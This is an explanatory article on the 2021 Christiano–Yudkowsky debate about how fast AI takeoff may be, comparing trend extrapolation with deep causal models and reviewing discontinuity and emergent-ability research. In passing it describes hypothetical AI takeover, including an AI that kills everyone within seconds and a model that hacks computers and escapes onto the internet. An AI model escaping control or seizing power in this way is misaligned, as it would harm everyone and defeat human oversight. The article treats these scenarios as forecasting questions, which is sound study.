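# Trend extrapolation and deep models as ways of forecasting AI takeoff

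## The 2021 conversations and the two forecasts

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. None has happened yet, and researchers who expect one disagree about how long it will last, what the years before it will look like, and how to forecast either. Some extrapolate from measured rates of progress, while others reason from a theory of what intelligence is. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about both takeoff and how to forecast it in a series of online chats in September 2021.

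Different sources use the same takeoff terms to mean different things. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It also repeats the scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow takeoff" lasts a few years, so it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines, meaning how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, so a person can consistently believe that advanced AI is forty years away and that the takeoff will then last only an afternoon.

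"FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, with little time between the steps. "Gradualism" is the view that somewhat weaker AI will have large effects years before very powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky had defended the fast view since a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and by 2021 Christiano had become the best-known gradualist.

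### Who talked, when and in what form

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, hosted the conversations. The forum index, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the other main participants as Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Richard Ngo, who had by then moved to OpenAI.

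Ngo and Yudkowsky talked first, mostly about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Prediction was already a point of dispute. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes on the series, records with some impatience how often Ngo returned to the subject of advance predictions. Ngo also asked Yudkowsky to respond to an essay of Christiano's on takeoff. On 14 September Yudkowsky spent more than four hours pasting the essay into the chat passage by passage and responding live. Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and he and Yudkowsky argued until after midnight. On 20 September Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, beginning with the history of chess engines.

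Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the logs and posted them from November 2021. According to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the last of them went up on 28 February 2022. MIRI describes the transcripts as deliberately raw, and in them people type over one another, lose patience, and give numerical estimates after little thought. Yudkowsky wrote at the end of his commentary that he no longer had the energy for calm arguments. The logs are good evidence of how each man reasons when challenged, but weaker evidence of his considered views.

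### Christiano's essay and its test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) had made the gradualist case on Christiano's blog three years earlier. He agreed with the fast-takeoff camp about how much a superintelligent AI could do, but disagreed about what would happen before one existed. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier and many people will be trying. He also argued that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims are right, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that earlier systems have already transformed. Christiano thought the gap between the two AIs would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

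Most of the essay then goes through the reasons people give for expecting a sudden jump. One is that humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees despite small biological differences. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it all the time. Another is that general intelligence may depend on one missing insight, a "secret sauce". He replied that few technologies have worked like that. A third is that AI may improve itself explosively. He wrote that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. He allowed that the historical record has exceptions, the biggest being nuclear weapons. In his summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

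Christiano defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output, the total value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first single year in which output doubles. He also claimed that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

An economy growing at a steady 3% a year, close to the present pace, doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. Christiano predicted that the world would spend several years growing at something like 19% a year, which people alive at the time would hardly miss, before growth reached 100%.

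The test is an imperfect measure of smoothness. A commenter under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked through a simple case in which AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from one to three times human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only 1/81 of what humans produced, so the total rose from about 1.01 units to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in the human part carries that rise past a full doubling, and Christiano's condition narrowly holds. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI is producing only about an eighth of human output. In the four years before it, the economy has grown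 by roughly a quarter, even counting ordinary growth of 3% a year in the human part. The condition fails, although AI output grew exponentially at a constant rate throughout. A gradualist about technology could therefore still lose on the economic test if the curve were steep enough.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the label "slow takeoff". Christiano had written that slower takeoff means faster progress, in the sense that he expected AI to have a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The claim is true of the years just before superintelligence if its arrival date is held fixed. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large effects also come later, counting from 2021.

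### Yudkowsky's mainline

In the essay, Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view at all. In what he called his "mainline", the course of events he thought most likely, the world economy never has a year of 3,000% growth. It keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds and uses the planet for its own purposes.

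He expected the economy to look ordinary for so long because, he argued, cleverness no longer limits output in most industries. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. Building more houses or opening borders would raise output a great deal, but governments forbid both. A merely very capable AI would run into the same obstacles. He suggested that the company that ends the world might have technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but that everyone would die a few years before regulators would normally have approved it. So many forces push world output back to its trend that it stays there until an AI appears that can act without anybody's approval.

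Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore gave opposite answers on Christiano's own test. Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of world output would come before the first one-year doubling, if consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the latter. He did not claim that his theory strictly ruled out an earlier four-year doubling. He sketched a case in which somebody uses a persuasive language model to win voters over to open borders and housebuilding, which doubles world output in four years while real general intelligence is still some way off. He thought this case far-fetched, and added that everyone would still die afterwards.

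Practical planning depends a good deal on who is right. In a slow takeoff, according to Alexander, people could test AI systems a little below human level, and governments would have time to respond to changes that everyone could see. But many companies and states would be pushing AI forward at once, with nobody in control. A fast takeoff would give little warning, so researchers would need to have safety methods ready beforehand, without having tried them on anything comparable.

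### Why the talk turned to method

The September chat began as an attempt to tell these two very different futures apart. Yudkowsky had written in his commentary that people who accept arguments like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by events. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, the language model GPT-3, and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. Christiano answered that, so far as Yudkowsky's views had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they had been much more wrong than right. He offered to bet on 2025, and told Yudkowsky that he had to be able to say something in advance if he wanted to say later that events had vindicated him.

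They then spent about two hours looking for something to bet on, without much success. Christiano proposed betting on whether the world would have a year of 10% growth in output before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's story much better than his own, but said it was still possible under his model. Christiano also saw immediately that he could win such a bet while both men were alive to settle it, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

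Yudkowsky gave his own account of the problem in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that his story looks like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano's looks like smooth growth that continues until it smoothly ends the world. Both knew the research on good forecasting and were inclined to extend any straight-line trends over the next few years, so the early parts of their forecasts could be nearly the same. Yudkowsky added that Christiano tended to talk about revenue and investment, which he himself had never studied closely, while he tended to talk about what AI would be able to do near the end. Christiano doubted that the forecasts overlapped so much, because he thought someone who expects the world to be full of jumps should also expect more of them next year.

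The underlying disagreement was about where a forecast should start. Yudkowsky complained that the 2018 essay took smooth progress as the default, with each counterargument tested on whether it was strong enough to overturn that default. He imagined an essay that instead took fast takeoff as the default, with each argument for slow takeoff rejected in the same way. Neither procedure shows which default is right. Deciding that requires a view about what kind of evidence forecasts should rest on, and the two men held very different views.

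Christiano relied mainly on trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast something has been changing, projecting that rate forward, and correcting for known changes in whatever drives it. For example, a town council planning school places plots the past ten years of enrolment, extends the line three years, and raises the estimate if builders are about to finish a new estate. The council doesn't need a theory of why families have children, but it does need consistent enrolment counts and some reason to think the forces behind the trend will persist. The method yields numbers and dates, so anyone can check the forecast later.

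Yudkowsky relied on a deep model, a theory of causes from which a forecaster can derive predictions even where nobody has measured a trend. Suppose someone has fixed a bookshelf to bare plaster with short screws. The shelf has held every book so far, so its owner, extrapolating from that record, expects it to hold the next one. A visitor who knows about plaster and screws expects it to fall if the owner keeps adding books. She can't say which book will bring it down, and until the day it falls, her forecast for tomorrow is the same as the owner's. Similarly, Yudkowsky told Christiano that his more confident statements were about what happens after AI gets past an early period of turbulence, which he expected to be strange.

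A deep model of AI is harder to hold to account than the visitor's claim about the shelf, because the visitor can point to other shelves that have fallen, while nobody can point to other takeoffs. If the model and its rival give the same forecast for every year that people can check, events in those years will not favour either. Christiano said he could accept a disagreement with no consequences that anyone could observe beforehand, but that Yudkowsky should not then claim credit for a worldview that makes great predictions. This leaves open whether someone who claims to know the eventual outcome must also put forecasts on record about the next few years, and what grounds other people have for believing him if he does not.

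## How Christiano forecasts from trends

Christiano calculates takeoff speed from a measured trend. He extends the trend to the point where AI contributes as much to AI research as people do, and estimates how fast the field will be moving by then. Other people can repeat the calculation with their own numbers.

### From a measured rate to a takeoff speed

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a suitable measure of AI progress exists. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph would be. Christiano suggested the amount of computing a fixed task requires, which falls as methods improve. He also suggested holding spending fixed and tracking the quality of the output, or the revenue it earns. For board games he proposed the Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses. He admitted that the hard part might be combining progress on many tasks into one number that people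 care about.

Once the forecaster has a measure, they find how fast it has improved in the past. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 21 September, Christiano gave the example of image recognition, where the computing needed to train a program to a fixed standard had been taking a little over a year to halve. Cotra then summarised the rest of his procedure, which is to look at how past effort has turned into cheaper hardware and better software and how fast effort is growing, and to project both forward.

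The correction for effort matters because a trend plotted against calendar years doesn't separate how much work people do from how much progress that work produces. If spending has doubled every year and is about to level off, progress will slow even though the research is no harder than before. Progress will speed up if a large company enters a field where only hobbyists had worked.

Christiano also considered the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to a task as humans do. He expected one in each domain as AI gradually became more useful there. For takeoff, the relevant task is AI research. He argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, and asked Yudkowsky why it would instead overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. He said one would likewise expect human culture to have overtaken biological evolution when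 the two were changing at the same speed. If he is right, progress at the crossover will be about as fast as it was just before, which people can measure. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful.

He illustrated this with a series of doubling times. Suppose human researchers double the output of AI systems every year for several years. At the crossover, AI adds as much progress as the humans do, so research runs twice as fast and the next doubling takes six months. The improved AI speeds up research again, and the doubling after that takes three months.

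| Doubling after AI takes over | Months it takes | Months since takeover | Output compared with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3 | 9 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 4th | 0.75 | 11.25 | 16 times |
| 5th | 0.375 | 11.625 | 32 times |

Each doubling takes half the time left in the year, so all the doublings together never take more than twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12). After ten doublings, output is 1,024 times what it was at the takeover, and less than nine hours of the year remain. In the four years before the takeover, output had grown only 16-fold. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but a great deal could happen before then.

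Christiano called this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him, and he thought it fairly unlikely. In this scenario, AI and human researchers are perfect substitutes, so each adds to the total without making the other more productive, and earlier AI has had no effect on the physical economy. Christiano expected people and AI working together to do better than AI alone. In that case, research would begin to accelerate before AI could match people unaided, and the change would be more gradual.

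The twelve-month total also depends on every doubling taking the same amount of research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals shrink by a quarter each time instead of by half, and the series lasts two years. If each takes twice as much, every doubling takes six months and there is no explosion. The measured rate therefore gives only the length of the first doubling, and the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how quickly research gets harder.

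Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if AI sped up every part of research except journal editing. Christiano said he meant the actual output of the whole field, including any bottlenecks, so he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept AI from ever doubling that output. He also said he would expect a very fast takeoff if people refused to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability and later changed their minds, because by then AI could have far surpassed human researchers.

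More basically, Yudkowsky didn't see a clear meaning in an AI being "roughly as fast as the humans". He imagined a series of weird prototypes, each good at some things and bad at others. If AI research is like that, nobody can draw the two curves whose crossing point Christiano wanted to find.

### Industry and innovation

Christiano expected some trends to hold better than others. He thought progress is steadiest where many people are already spending a lot of money, because they have found the easy improvements and any new idea is small compared with what they have built. Progress is most prone to sudden jumps where few people work, because one well-funded team can do in a year or two what would have taken hobbyists ten years. Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether advanced AI would resemble an "innovation" or a performance measure for an entire "industry", and Christiano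 accepted that description.

Christiano granted that innovations cause jumps. An AI project may hardly work until its builders learn of a better training technique, but the leading projects have usually found such techniques already. He also thought that innovations rarely matter much to the world at first, because they start small and become more like industries as they grow. In his view, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had already made much of that change. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had been a prototype that changed many people's minds very quickly. By 2021, he said, a new idea was increasingly likely to be worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where plenty of people were working, he saw only "a long slog".

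As a rule of thumb, Christiano would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than was spent on it, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it had worked. He put spending in 2021 at about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before takeoff. An industry that has already invested trillions is hard to surprise. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

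All this relies on investors noticing what is valuable early enough, which Yudkowsky doubted. Stock markets were falling that week on bad news about Evergrande, a Chinese property company whose troubles he had read about several weeks before. If the most heavily traded markets in the world react late and abruptly, he asked, why should AI's economic impact arrive early and smoothly? Christiano told readers, without stating a conclusion, that the market had fallen 1.5% since Friday after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2% fall is close to noise and said he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande. The example does little to weaken Christiano's argument, which needs investors to put large sums into the right technology before it becomes decisive. They could do that even in a market that sometimes moves suddenly by a few per cent.

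### How far ahead of trend was AlphaGo?

According to Christiano, Go was a natural place for a jump because individual programmers had been setting the standard until DeepMind arrived with a large team. This doesn't settle how large the jump was, and he revised his estimate of its size considerably.

Christiano began by measuring the strength of Go programs in stones, a unit taken from the extra stones a weaker player receives as a handicap. He said programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and played like a strong amateur by 2012. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to faster hardware during play. The old trend had roughly held up to that version, which was already within one or two stones of the best humans.

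DeepMind's later program, which Christiano called AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and departed further from the trend, gaining about eight more stones. He attributed some of that gain to extra computing power and granted that DeepMind had finished about five years ahead of its nearest competitor.

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress in Go. He said Elo was the obvious choice, and he worried that somebody had fiddled with the data after the fact until they found a unit that made events look predictable. Going from strong amateur to top professional seemed to him an enormous leap to make in four years.

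So Christiano did the calculation again in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, according to DeepMind's figures, which is 16 years of progress at that rate. It had taken about five years, so AlphaZero was about 11 years ahead of the trend.

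He subtracted at least two years for the hardware the program used while playing. He also allowed for the fact that self-play exaggerates differences between very strong programs. That left seven to nine years. In a later note, he wrote that his best guess was probably ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He added that he had also understated how much of the gap lay in reaching the level of Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat in 2016.

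The answer depends on the assumed past rate. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 Elo points, so progress of one stone a year would be 230 points a year instead of 200. AlphaZero would then represent 14 years of progress and be nine years ahead of the trend before any deductions. At either rate, someone who had extended the old line from 2012 without allowing for DeepMind's arrival would have been badly wrong within five years.

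Christiano's method allows for it, at least in principle. He said the important input for such a forecast would be how progress depends on research spending, to predict what happens when a large team replaces a single programmer. He thought most reasonable assumptions about that would have given a roughly correct forecast. But he was speaking five years after the match, and he said he shouldn't get too much credit for explaining it then.

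Christiano had a good reply to the charge of hindsight. He used "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and the graph of past progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, so nobody had invented the measure to fit the result. Yudkowsky then asked for evidence that Christiano had said at the time that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. This was harder to supply, and Christiano went to search his old comments. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed with them. The 2014 graph shows that someone could have made a better forecast, but not that people who rely on trends did so.

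Christiano based his confidence on the wider history of forecasting. He thought it showed that trend extrapolation works so much better than other methods that the best quick check on a prediction is whether it extends a trend, and how far. Yudkowsky agreed that people had used graphs well to predict solar power and computer chips. His counterexample was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated how much a humanlike machine would need. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that amount before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky said the computing trend had held up well, but the AI forecasts drawn from it had failed because Moravec had left out the algorithms. Christiano read the book as predicting human-level AI in about 2030, which was still a reasonable guess in 2021.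 After looking at the passage, they still disagreed about which of the two dates Moravec had meant.

### Which past technologies is AI like?

Anyone who argues from how technologies usually develop has to choose which technologies to include, a set forecasters call a reference class. Christiano used a very broad one. He expected AI to be like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels, genome sequencing, "or basically anything else". He said Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons.

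Yudkowsky answered that he could as easily point to the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. He had also brought up Bitcoin, saying that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. The Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and aviation became an industry in the meantime.

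Christiano found the atomic bomb a harder case and called it the outer limit of what looked plausible. But he said the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. The bomb would have needed a few more years and a few tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky asked drily whether Christiano would like to dismiss the bomb too, since it must look like business as usual on some industry-wide graph.

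AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimated that nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit of weight. It found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak. Both men can therefore cite nuclear weapons in support of their views. But the bomb released so much energy for its weight that a single aircraft could destroy a city, and a forecaster who tracked only cost could have missed the change that mattered most to its residents.

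Yudkowsky thought the class Christiano really had in mind was the semiconductor industry, with many rivals making small improvements towards goals they could all see. He allowed that AI might turn out like that, but objected to treating it as the default. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but few yet know. If the route to powerful AI is a secret in this sense, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, even while trillions are going into AI in general. He pointed out that companies had put billions into better software before AlphaGo, and that this had not made progress in Go smooth.

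Christiano replied that hardly any of the software money had gone into Go. A commenter on LessWrong objected that, in replies of this kind, the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers came along, flight was fairly crowded if one counts balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight wasn't. If a small group one day builds world-changing AI with some new "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say that the theory predicted the jump, because AI had been a crowded field but Technology X had not.

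To avoid this, Christiano defined a field by what people are trying to achieve. If a goal is obviously very valuable, he wrote, many people will work towards it using many different approaches, including any that turns out to be Technology X. He then appealed to base rates, meaning how often something happens across comparable cases. One could tell the same story about better solar panels, rockets, semiconductors or fusion reactors. If such surprises were common, those fields would have had many of them, but he believed that most progress in heavily funded fields had been gradual. New technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and in important fields people notice and invest before the new technology overtakes the old one. A forecaster can then follow two smooth curves and estimate where they will meet.

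The commenter accepted much of this but doubted that it made AI predictable far ahead. A really new idea may change the slope of the curve without causing a sudden jump, so that a line fitted to earlier years becomes less and less accurate. Christiano replied that AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely to within five.

Christiano was less certain than the argument can make him sound. He gave a one in three chance to a takeoff that was fast by his own economic test, and perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected. He had believed that a takeoff that was fast by his test would have no historical precedent. A reader pointed out that one reconstruction of past output shows two comparable accelerations around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano was sceptical of the figures but conceded that his claim had been wrong.

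### Counting jumps in the historical record

An argument from base rates needs a count of past cases, and AI Impacts had made one. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose measures for which they could find data, calculated the rate of progress before each new data point, and expressed any jump as years of progress at that rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 has brought 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years.

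AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred years' progress. Some of these jumps appeared only because the earlier data were too poor to show a clear trend. The researchers judged which jumps were "robust", meaning that they clearly broke with what came before. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of more than a hundred years' progress, and ten events produced all of these jumps. On average, they accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

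The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so the 32% is far too high as an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts treats it as at best an upper bound, though it notes that it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, counted "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the post supposes, the figure falls to 8%. Rohin Shah argued for a lower starting point for AI, perhaps 5%. A technology is much more likely to jump at some point in its history than at one particular stage, and the dispute about takeoff concerns the stage around human level.

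These figures fit Christiano's claim that most progress is gradual, but not his remark to Yudkowsky that nobody could find "almost anything" like the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind, unless a jump has to be important to count as similar. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events, and several fit Christiano's view that big jumps happen where little is at stake. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon. However, the list also includes the atomic bomb and the transatlantic telegraph, which were important.

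The *Great Eastern* also shows how much a forecast depends on the curve the forecaster fits. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship sizes, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A hyperbola keeps steepening towards a vertical line, and it matched the Royal Navy's ships rather better than an exponential did.

The survey provides little evidence about AI itself. Chess ratings showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet appeared, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had identified Go as a particularly important case to check, adjusting for hardware, but the completed studies do not include it. Christiano's first estimate of five years would not have counted as a discontinuity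 on AI Impacts' scale, and his last estimate of ten years is exactly at the threshold.

Some of the largest jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement all at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957 in the record for delivering a weapon across the ocean. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far, so the first one to succeed had to be much faster than any aeroplane. The transatlantic record, which aeroplanes then held, gave no warning of this jump, but Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

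## Whether smooth measures foretell the abilities that matter

In 2021, researchers could predict fairly well how a general score called perplexity would improve as language models grew. But they couldn't calculate how far it had to improve before a model could write working software or break into a computer, whereas physicists can calculate how fast a missile must go to cross an ocean. Several people raised this objection to Christiano's method in the long comment thread that followed on LessWrong.

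### Perplexity and GPT-3

A language model works through a text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Perplexity shows how well it did. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A model that gives the actual next word a probability of 1/20 every time has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers sometimes report bits per character instead, which expresses the same information on a logarithmic scale and per character rather than per word.

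Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who writes questions for the prediction site Metaculus, plotted the perplexity of successive models on the Penn Treebank, a standard test text. GPT-3 beat the earlier trend by only about a year or two of ordinary progress, which Barnett didn't find very impressive.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for arguing that language models would keep improving as they grew, thought this was a precise answer to the wrong question. GPT-3 mattered because it could do things nobody had predicted, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. According to Gwern, a score of 0.80 bits per character doesn't explain why a model at that level is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. He suspected that the perplexity curve was smooth only because it averaged over hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which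 improved abruptly.

He made the point with an imaginary interview. The interviewer asks at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, and the forecaster can only extend the line. The forecaster doesn't know which abilities will come next or how much money another 0.01 bits would earn, though he can say how much computer time it would take. Gwern then challenged Barnett to describe the best systems of November 2023, two years ahead. Barnett admitted he knew of nobody who had predicted in 2018 which abilities would appear at which size of model, but said that was a much more specific question than whether a model with GPT-3's measured performance would exist.

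Yudkowsky took up Gwern's argument and called the gradualist position a "shell game". He said that AI's visible abilities do "weird jumpy things", somebody points to an underlying trend line that had been smooth all along, and then everyone is supposed to expect the visible abilities of advanced AI to develop gradually too. He was willing to believe that smooth lines would continue even as the world ended. He said they would be useful if people had watched AI develop on a few other planets and noted where on the line each ability appeared.

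### What the gradualists replied

Christiano called the shell-game charge "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast which jobs AI would do, what people would pay for that work and how AI would score on existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones, and was sceptical of anyone who couldn't propose any.

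Barnett added that researchers study how perplexity relates to performance on particular tasks. For Google's chatbot of the time, they had found a nearly linear relation between perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. He expected sharp bends in such relations to be fairly rare, though he allowed that arithmetic might show one. He also found it a bit suspicious that the abilities said to jump were the ones that were hard to measure.

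One commenter answered that arithmetic is easy to measure and had still improved abruptly. Developers make each new model much larger than the last, so performance can move halfway up a curve in one step, even if the curve would look smooth had they built all the sizes in between. Another commenter compared perplexity to the falling cost of transistors. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from that trend, but anyone who trusted it knew that more surprises were coming. Perplexity alone can probably justify only a general expectation of important new abilities, not a forecast of which ones will appear or when.

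"Progress is smooth" can mean that a measure improves steadily, that an ability improves steadily with the measure, or that the effect on the world grows steadily with the ability. Barnett's graph was evidence about the measure, and Gwern disputed the link from the measure to abilities, not the graph itself. Christiano could avoid both links by extrapolating the trend in revenue directly. But this works only for effects that have already begun, and a hacking ability that no AI has yet shown has no past rate to extend.

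A measure can improve smoothly and still fail to predict an ability. Suppose a job takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. If the AI's accuracy on each step rises by ten percentage points a year, its chance of finishing the job is that accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Year | Accuracy on each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
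| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

If the AI is given a hundred such jobs in each of the first two years, there is about an even chance that it fails all two hundred. Three years later it finishes more than a third of them. The right-hand column is also smooth, but it stays so close to zero at first that an ordinary test gives little warning of the later rise.

A forecaster who knows the job has ten steps can calculate the right-hand column from the left-hand one. But if the job really has fifty steps, 90% accuracy on each gives only a 0.5% chance of finishing. Gwern complained that nobody knows the number of steps for the abilities people worry about.

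An AI's abilities can also improve steadily without having a steady economic effect. If a firm will hand over a ten-step job only when the AI completes it 95% of the time, it will wait until accuracy on each step reaches about 99.5%. Until then, the AI's improvement produces no revenue from that firm.

### Research on sudden abilities

The following year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so someone who had seen the jump in one family could not have predicted the size at which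 it would occur in the other.

A flat trend could also mislead experts. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context. The OpenAI researchers who built GPT-3 suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google later beat chance with a larger model of much the same design.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed apparently sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability of about p⁵, so its score stays low until p is high. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by counting wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the smallest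 models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

This was good evidence for Barnett's view that a jumpy measure often has a closely related smooth one. It was weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the jump, because the researchers knew which tasks to rescore. An answer with most of its digits right is also of little use to someone who needs the right sum. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability counts as emergent if it looks sudden under one score but gradual under another. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the scoring argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

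Wei and colleagues had already noted that sudden abilities also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the lack of partial credit for long answers can't explain them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the cause in five families of models. On a school science test, the log of the probability a model gave to the correct answer was strongly correlated with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to those of the other options, the share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong.

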